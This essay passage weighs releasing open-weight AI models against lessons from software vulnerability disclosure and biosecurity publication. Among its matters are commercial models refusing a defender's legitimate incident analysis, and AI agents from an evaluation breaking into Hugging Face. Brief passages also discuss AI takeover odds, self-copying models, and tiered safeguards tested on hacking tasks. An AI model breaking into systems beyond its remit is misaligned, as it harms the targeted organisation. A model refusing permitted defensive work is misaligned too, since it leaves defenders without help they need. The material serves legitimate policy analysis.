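Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single developer. If Kimi K2.5 is already public and nobody can recall it, withholding K2.6 protects people only from the difference between the two. A government writing a rule for every developer can affect the whole series of releases. It could compare each new model with what was public on some fixed date, or set a level of ability that no open model may pass. A fixed limit would sometimes stop a developer whose model was barely better than one already public, which would seem unfair and prevent little harm, but any limit on a gradual process has this drawback.

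Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Zhang adds that people have to agree on a baseline before they can compare results, and that they often find it difficult to agree on one.

### Where would the line be?

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded with *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the source of the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. He thought that releasing the weights of a model this capable would probably do more good than harm, though he called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and wouldn't campaign for a release.

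His reasoning depends on a much larger danger. He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. He thinks open weights could reduce this danger through safety research and public awareness. To make up for 100,000 deaths a year, open weights would have to reduce the expected deaths by only about one part in 16,000 for each year the 100,000 deaths continued.

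Without that benefit, Greenblatt thinks the release would be harmful. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% of GDP compared with selling the same model as a service, and he doubts that it would. On his figures, people who think AI takeover is far-fetched should worry more than he does about open weights at this level. If expected deaths from takeover were a thousand times lower than he believes, open weights would have to reduce the danger by about one part in 16 for each year to offset the deaths from the release, which is a lot to expect.

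He thinks releases will probably become harmful on balance once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or once they can copy themselves to new computers and keep themselves running. He also expects much greater danger once models can speed up the development of new biological weapons, as opposed to helping amateurs make known ones, though he is less certain that this alone would make releases harmful on balance. He objects to releases that reveal important training methods other leading developers don't know, so he doesn't treat weights and recipes as entirely separate.

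Readers disputed both sides of his calculation. One argued that he had overestimated the benefits, because safety researchers had barely used the full-sized R1 and mostly worked with models of 8 billion or 32 billion weights. These smaller models would give researchers most of the benefit, and their developers could remove biology from the training data without losing many customers. Another reader replied that researchers do use models with 70 billion weights, and may use larger ones as the tools improve.

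Another critic thought Greenblatt's estimate of the danger was too high, because people have long been able to think of cheap ways to do enormous damage and terrorists have hardly ever tried them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but answered that his estimate assumes only a small number of slightly competent attempts. Others thought his figures were too low, or that he had left out some risks. For example, a pandemic might make governments worse at handling AI when it mattered most, and a country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model, might be able to fine-tune one for weapons work.

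AI companies and their shareholding employees gain a lot if people believe open models are deadly, and one reader dismissed the whole subject as self-serving for that reason. But that motive is a poor explanation for an essay that advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open weights at this level.

Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether a particular model has crossed Greenblatt's first line. He gave a 35% chance that o3, used skilfully, had already crossed the thresholds in some companies' safety policies. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had access to o3 and Claude Opus 4 without safety classifiers. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain, but the data were also consistent with no gain or with one as high as 2.6-fold. This result makes it less likely that o3 had crossed the line, at least for laboratory work, but models have improved considerably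 since.

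## Who gains from publication, and whom does withholding delay?

A release helps some people more than others, and some of those it helps are defenders. Security researchers have long faced this problem with software vulnerabilities, because publishing a flaw informs criminals as well as the people who can fix it.

### How researchers came to publish software flaws

Until the early 1990s, researchers mostly reported software flaws privately to the vendor and let it decide what to do. Vendors often did little, since customers who hadn't heard of a flaw couldn't complain about it. Frustrated researchers began posting full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Publicity made vendors act, but until they did, anyone on the list could use the details to attack their customers. Most researchers have since settled on coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor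 privately, set a deadline and publish when it expires.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, helped make 90 days the usual deadline. By 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within that time, according to the team's figures in Security Magazine. From 2021, Project Zero also held back the details for 30 days after a fix so that users had time to install it. Installation can be slow because, as Willis (2025) of Project Zero pointed out, a fix to a shared component has to reach the companies that use the component in their products before their customers can install it.

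This arrangement works only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the deadline, and AI has made that assumption much less safe. In November 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days. Language models make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and they let attackers work out what a patch repairs almost as soon as it appears. Project Zero now publishes after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reported that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

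Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero thinks this kind of wait gives users a false sense of secrecy.

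Short deadlines can cause problems too. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and might push vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, would eventually "burn out and give up". Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) cites a Reuters report that experts and US officials blame rushed patches for a string of outages at airlines and banks. But long deadlines don't guarantee secrecy. The same column describes two serious flaws, one in PHP and one in Java, whose details leaked within about a month of each other, forcing developers to rush out the fixes.

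### Why publication often helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what decides whether publication reduces misuse or increases it. For attackers, they consider two things:

- Would they get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers?
- Could they use it? This depends on whether they read and understand research, how much else they would need, and whether they could turn knowledge meant for defence into a better attack.

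The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

- How many extra people would start work on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard would it be to get everyone to adopt it?

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone covers different people for a training recipe than for a set of weights.

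Publishing a software flaw, after giving the vendor time to fix it, usually helps defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast flaws in software with flaws in locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following his own field's custom of publishing flaws, but locks can't be fixed with an update as software can. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks building by building.

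### Can anyone patch society?

Many harms from AI are more like the locks, in that the weakness is hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Warning everyone to be suspicious may also make people stop believing true things.

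Software that detects AI-made text or speech could help defenders, but an attacker who has the detector can run every fake through it and use only those that pass. A detector for telephone fraud might also have to monitor everyone's calls. The defenders who would benefit most from a publication are often large technology companies, whose many AI researchers might have reached the same result without it.

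Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, so a publication that makes misuse worse could still be worthwhile for its contribution to science or the economy.

In 2020, the main worry about publishing language models was fake text. Today's models also find flaws in software, which programmers can patch, so the comparison with computer security fits better than it did then. It still doesn't fit closely, because publishing a software flaw reveals one weakness that one patch removes, while publishing a capable model's weights lets anyone look for weaknesses in any program, including old ones that nobody maintains.

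### GPT-2 and Grover

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It called this plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. It then released larger versions in stages. After releasing one with 774 million weights, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model in a few months unless misuse of that version or research by its partners changed its mind.

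OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, 264 days after announcing it. The company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help. Two master's students at Brown University had already published their own version to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same and that withholding the original was futile.

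A team at the University of Washington argued for releasing Grover, a model it built to write fake news. The team said that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy doesn't work. A model that writes fake articles can also help detect them. But the team found that once a detector had filtered Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them.

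Shevlane and Dafoe thought the first of these arguments applied mainly to the most capable attackers. A government's propagandists might be able to build Grover from scratch, but many fraudsters couldn't.

In practice the two teams behaved much alike. The Allen Institute for AI also released Grover in stages, and for several months researchers had to email the Grover team to get its larger models. Oren Etzioni, who then led the institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, said the field needed examples of how to handle risky research and had to create them itself. GPT-2 set a precedent, but it's weak evidence that staging prevents harm. Hardly anyone seems to have misused the model after its full release, so there may have been little harm to prevent.

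### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that looked much more dangerous because it had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reported that day that Anthropic was giving it only to a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike among them, and describes the aim as a "head start" for defenders.

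This case is much closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure than GPT-2 was, because the partners could use the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

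Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check them, report them and write patches. Much of the world's software is open source, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures relayed by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. There were 202 patches by September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 217 by November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

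The 202 patches amount to about 7% of the 2,736 findings that had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which is low for a project meant to get ahead of attackers. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared the patches with 26,153 findings, which gives a rate of under 1%. That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products, and those fixes may account for most of the benefit. Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 100 in a normal month. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. In the same month, Anthropic claimed that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey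 of partners, so outsiders can't easily check it, and it counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed. In another of Garrity's counts, attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing.

A head start also helps only the people who get it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations to the project, but that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

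Since October, vetted security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models, each with fewer safeguards than the last. Anthropic tested the two lower levels on 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks at the level for purely defensive work and none at the level for teams authorized to test systems by attacking them. Ordinary users couldn't get past the first prompt on any task. Managed access can therefore come in degrees, though Anthropic has to decide who counts as a defender.

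### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, divides the people a release affects into three groups, whereas the waiting calculation for irreversible releases combined all the harm into one total. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, will make some effort to get a model. Opportunists will misuse one only if it's cheap and easy to get. Defenders include the many companies and volunteers who maintain software.

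Withholding a model delays only those who can't find a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled one or a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. After *t* years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is exp(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to the group, then immediate release adds, on average:

*added capability = q × exp(−λt)*

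The table uses Commey's baseline rates, looks one year ahead and sets *q* to 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | about 0 | very long | almost none | nearly 1 |

The main argument against withholding is that release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, who would more often have had a substitute by then anyway. But release helps opportunists even more than it helps defenders.

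Commey made these rates up for illustration, and other values can reverse the ranking. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 for attackers and only 0.22 for defenders. The ranking also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's own baseline, the model is worth 1.10 to attackers and 0.95 to defenders, so their gains are closer, at 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. With the rates in the table, attackers would gain more if the model were over 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders.

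The rate for opportunists is probably the least realistic. On hacking tasks, open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and anyone can download an open model. If opportunists waited six months on average, a rate of 2, release would add only 0.14 for them after a year. It would add 0.61 after three months, so withholding would still protect people from opportunists for a short time.

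Open releases also make it less likely that attackers gain a lead. Commey treats each group's search as independent, but when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. (Running it is another matter, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips.)

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to counting rivals' releases at all. They accept that attackers' own discoveries matter, but think researchers should ignore the possibility that another team will publish and instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. As with marginal risk, Commey's approach suits a single developer, while Shevlane and Dafoe's suits anyone writing a rule for all developers.

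### When does release beat control?

Commey next asks how quickly sophisticated attackers would have to find substitutes for release to be better than managed access. In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to what attackers can do. Let *H* be all the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Part of it happens even under managed access, because they eventually find a substitute. That part is:

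*λ ÷ (λ + ρ)*

Here ρ is the discount rate, which makes later harms count for less. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year. With the baseline rate of 0.95 for attackers, 73% of *H* happens anyway.

If these attackers had no other route to the model, the net harm from release would be *H*, plus the opportunists' misuse and any irreversible damage, minus the benefits of openness, including better defence. θ is this net harm as a share of *H*. Release is better than withholding whenever the share of *H* that would occur even if the model were withheld is larger than θ.

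If θ is 0.6, release is better if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within about 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, that limit falls to about 8.6 months. If opportunists' misuse and irreversible damage outweigh the benefits of openness, θ is above 1 and managed access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. "The Chinese army will have it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because even if it is true, it may not justify giving the model to every fraudster as well.

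### Will a head start work?

A defender-first window gives chosen defenders the model some time before everyone else. It works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))*

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 per year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a one-year window works about 70% of the time. A longer window hardly helps, since even an endless one would work only 72% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window works 11% of the time.

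Something similar may explain Glasswing's uneven results. Suppose attackers need nine months on average to get a model as good as Mythos Preview. The numbers in this example are invented, though nine months is the middle of Anthropic's range for its rivals. With a one-year embargo, a company that repairs its software in a month on average would beat the attackers 90% of the time, while a volunteer project that takes a year on average would beat them only 39% of the time. Money for maintainers would probably help volunteer projects more than a longer embargo.

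Commey's full model compares four policies and treats large gaps between attackers and defenders as disproportionately harmful. At the baseline, the best policy is to give defenders access 1.72 years before everyone else. Open weights with safeguards are a close second, followed by managed access and then open weights with few restrictions. Safeguards can be worth including because they deter some opportunists, even though sophisticated attackers will remove them.

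Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, managed access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. Managed access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations when the range of assumptions was narrower and 32.3% when it was wider.

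The assumed benefits of openness affected the result at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes. Managed access came out ahead in 31.5% of cases when those benefits were in the lowest quarter of the range, and in 6.5% when they were in the highest quarter.

### What are the benefits of openness?

Supporters say open weights help defenders who can't use a closed service, and Commey describes a good example. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Its staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 records of what the attackers had done. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records were full of real attack commands. Staff finished the work by running the open-weight model GLM 5.2 themselves, which also kept the stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company.

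This shows that safeguards can get in a defender's way at a bad moment, but not that the weights had to be public. A developer could give vetted responders a private copy, or an emergency login with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that companies have a vetted model of their own ready. But a vetting scheme helps only those who have already joined, which a small company that has just been hacked may not have done.

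Open weights also help researchers, who can examine and retrain a model instead of only querying it. Studies of how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards would hardly have been possible without them. Research on GPT-2 was an early example of work that helped defence. OpenAI found that detectors were more accurate when trained on text from larger models. But for that purpose a developer could publish a large sample of a model's text without its weights, and much safety research uses small models anyway.

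Auditors also benefit, because anyone with the weights can keep the version they tested, run the same test again and let somebody else check the result. A closed service can change suddenly, so a hospital that tested it in March may be using a different version in June. However, most auditors with the weights would still lack the training data. A closed developer could also give outside auditors access, but it would choose them and could decide what they see.

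Competition is easier to measure. Meta said in 2024 that developers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta was promoting its own product, but the UK's AI Security Institute has since found open models cheaper than Claude on simulated attacks. That finding also supports the main objection, which is that low prices help attackers as much as anyone. Commey adds that companies' interests are a poor guide to what should be published. A company that sells access to its model may withhold too much, and one that publishes weights to undercut a rival may release too much, because other people bear the harm, whether from lost protection or from misuse.

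Astral Codex Ten argues that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, and compares dependence on a few companies' models to serfdom. Governments can also cut off access to a company's model, but nobody can cut off access to a file on a user's own computer. In June 2026, the United States ordered the suspension of all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Few individuals can run the largest models, which limits how widely open weights spread power. More people can run smaller models, but these are less useful for competing with large companies. Open weights also give criminals some of this power.

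Astral Codex Ten accepts that open models will probably cause some disasters, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It argues that small disasters will come first, because AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will react strongly to the first few deaths. The essay admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. A ban after the first attack would also leave every earlier model in circulation.

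### Five points for comparing AI with other fields

Five things mainly determine whether the experience of biologists, nuclear physicists and cryptographers applies to AI. One is whether there is still a chokepoint, a later step at which someone can stop misuse after the information is public. The table compares a software flaw with the weights of a capable model.

| | A software flaw | A capable model's weights |
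|---|---|---|
| What else does a user need? | Often just a short program that exploits it | Anything from a laptop to dozens of AI chips, and for a biological weapon, a laboratory and the skill to use it |
| Can defenders fix the weakness? | Usually, and often within weeks | Often for hacking, but slowly or not at all for faked voices and new diseases |
| How soon would others find it? | Sooner than before, and sometimes before the vendor has a patch | Within about four to seven months for hacking, if open models keep pace |
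| Can anyone limit the disclosure or undo it? | The finder can wait for a patch, and the patch makes the details less useful | The developer can limit access beforehand but can't recall copies |
| Does a chokepoint remain? | Rarely, apart from a network's other defences | Chips and cloud hosting for the largest models, and DNA suppliers for some biological weapons |

A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. For example, no patch protects people from a new virus, but its published genome is much less useful to someone who can't get the DNA.

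## What happened when biologists limited publication?

Biologists have argued about dangerous results for decades, but governments have seldom asked a journal to hold back part of a paper. The best-known attempt began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his group had made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked for the details to stay private. In June 2012, the journal Science published a revised version of the group's paper, including its data and methods.

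### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 was killing huge numbers of birds, but it rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate among known human cases at about 60%, though this figure leaves out people who caught the virus and never saw a doctor (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread easily among people.

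Two groups studied H5N1 in ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier's group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus until it could travel between the animals through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and an H1N1 flu virus. The hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The papers would warn health officials that a pandemic was possible and help them recognize worrying changes in wild viruses, but they might also help someone make a virus like the ones they described.

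The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups, and the government sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel it had created after the anthrax attacks of 2001. All 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding and promised a way for people with a legitimate need to get the details. The journals agreed, but Science insisted on a "written, transparent plan" for sharing the omitted details with responsible scientists who asked for them.

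In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It gave people time to argue about future experiments, but the two disputed manuscripts were already written.

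At a WHO meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It unanimously supported publishing all of Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

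The twelve experts in the majority and the six in the minority had the same manuscript by Fouchier, but disagreed about what it showed. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the altered viruses didn't seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they were, and that the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term. The minority also doubted the benefits, because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

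Even the majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

### Why redaction failed

The board said it changed its mind because the revised papers looked less dangerous and more useful. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that the board also changed its mind because its members had found that redaction couldn't work. There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job.

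Sharing the missing pages only with qualified scientists would have required someone to choose the scientists, check their identities, send them the pages and respond if one of them passed the pages on. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* observes that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should get the pages, partly because one research group was in the Netherlands and one journal was international. Many of the health officials who could use the findings worked in countries where H5N1 was common in birds. A majority of the board feared that these officials might stop cooperating on flu surveillance if the United States appeared to be keeping useful information from them.

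US policy had no suitable category for a partly secret paper either. Since 1985, the presidential directive NSDD-189 had treated the results of fundamental research as either free to publish or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* argues that classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the scientists had worked in unclassified laboratories, and that redaction was possible only if officials invoked export controls.

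The request also came late, after Fouchier had announced his main result in Malta. Holtcamp notes that it is virtually impossible to control the spread of a manuscript once somebody has written it. An editor can also refuse such a request. In 2005, the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the country's milk supply, but the journal published it.

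It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. If the papers had still seemed as alarming as they did in December, the government might have tried harder to build the system it had promised. The case is good evidence that nobody can improvise managed access in three months for a finished paper that health officials worldwide want to read. It is much weaker evidence about a system prepared in advance, which both sides of the board agreed the world badly needed.

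A company that sells access to an AI model already has much of the system needed to vet readers and share withheld material with them. But even a system set up in advance couldn't stop an approved reader from posting a paper's withheld pages. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked even though Meta vetted the people it gave them to.

### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government had legal power over Fouchier's paper, but the law it used was mainly about shipping dangerous goods. European Union rules require a licence to export certain pathogens and related technical data, but exempt basic research and information that is already public. According to the Dutch government, Fouchier learned very late that he would need a licence to send his manuscript abroad.

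Fouchier at first refused to apply for a Dutch export licence to publish his H5N1 study. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012, four days after the government consulted an international group of experts. *Science* published the paper in June.

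Erasmus then sued to overturn the requirement. It argued that the work was basic research and that the methods were well known. A court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. The judges held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists couldn't decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic (CIDRAP, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013). In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The appeal judges held that Erasmus had nothing to sue about because it had received its licence, and they didn't decide whether the government had been entitled to demand one.

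This left Dutch scientists with a rule that nobody had properly tested. The Dutch government told parliament in its 2015–16 session that researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that somebody publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, although readers abroad could read the article within minutes. He also described the academy's proposal for a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the proposal and kept making the decisions itself.

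Lists of dangerous items can also go out of date. Fouchier pointed out that the European list covered "highly pathogenic avian influenza virus" but didn't mention H7N9, another bird flu, which by then had killed 43 people in China. He concluded that the ruling wouldn't affect his plans to study H7N9. A list of controlled AI models would go out of date much faster.

### The 1918 genome and horsepox

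The H5N1 dispute, which was partly about methods, followed a 2005 dispute about a genome. American scientists published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu, which had killed tens of millions of people, and a second team reported that it had used the sequence to rebuild the virus. The NSABB reviewed the papers shortly before they appeared and approved publication.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, objected in a New York Times article, *Recipe for Destruction*. They called the genome essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and thought publishing it was more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb. Someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a virus requires no rare material and can spread by itself. They wanted international agreements to limit such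 publication and a large programme to develop defences.

More than twenty years later, nobody is known to have used the 1918 flu virus's sequence in an attack, and scientists have used it to study why the virus was so deadly. That is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe. Kurzweil and Joy were right that the raw materials are easier to get than uranium, but they gave less weight to the skill required. People today also have some immunity because they have caught related flu viruses or been vaccinated against them.

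In January 2018, a group led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported in PLOS ONE that it had rebuilt the horsepox virus from commercially purchased DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that isn't known to cause serious disease in people. The American company Tonix paid for the work and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The paper showed that such a virus could be rebuilt, and critics worried that it would help someone do the same with smallpox, whose genome was already public.

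Two other journals had turned down the horsepox paper before a PLOS committee on dual-use research decided that its benefits outweighed its risks. But Evans had told a WHO meeting about the result in 2016, and Science had reported it in 2017. It was already public that a laboratory could rebuild a pox virus, so the journals were deciding only whether to publish the details. US policy on dual-use research couldn't have stopped the experiment, because a private company had paid for it, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox wasn't on the American list of dangerous agents.

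### From papers to experiments

The NSABB had long argued that the search for dual-use problems should begin before a manuscript is finished. The White House adopted this view in a policy it issued as the board met in March 2012, and for the next fourteen years US rules mostly governed which experiments the government would fund. Most of the dates below come from Epstein's history.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
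|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First federal dual-use policy | Agencies review projects that involve any of 15 agents and could produce any of seven dangerous effects |
| February 2013 | Health department's H5N1 framework | Experiments like Fouchier's must meet seven conditions to get funding |
| September 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities and other recipients must oversee the research themselves |
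| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| December 2017 | Health department's pandemic-pathogen framework | The pause ends, and a department-level review replaces it |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules covers dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Funding for dangerous experiments stops, and the White House must replace the 2024 policy |
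| July 2026 | Replacement policy | Federal money may not pay for "dangerous gain-of-function" research at all |

One of the seven conditions in 2013 was that researchers expected to share the information broadly to benefit global health. Officials would therefore be reluctant to fund an experiment whose results would have to be kept secret. This avoided a repeat of the H5N1 dispute, but it also ruled out some research that might have been useful to a small, vetted group.

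Another condition was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would probably never exist outside the laboratory, preparing for it brings little benefit, and the research is the most likely source of an outbreak. He criticizes the 2024 policy for dropping the principle.

That policy did not take effect as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but President Trump signed his executive order the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order set a 120-day deadline for a replacement. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. The White House did not release the new policy until 28 July 2026.

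The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of, making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if this could seriously harm society. A single outside body must review less clear-cut projects. A researcher whose project unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies and institutions have until January 2027 to put most of this in place. Until they do, the suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues.

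The policy is much less strict about papers. Editors "could consider" stricter review of worrying manuscripts, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. A funding agency can still attach conditions about sharing information to a grant, so the government keeps some influence over publication. The policy lists "an information hazard" among the possible harms to society but doesn't define the term.

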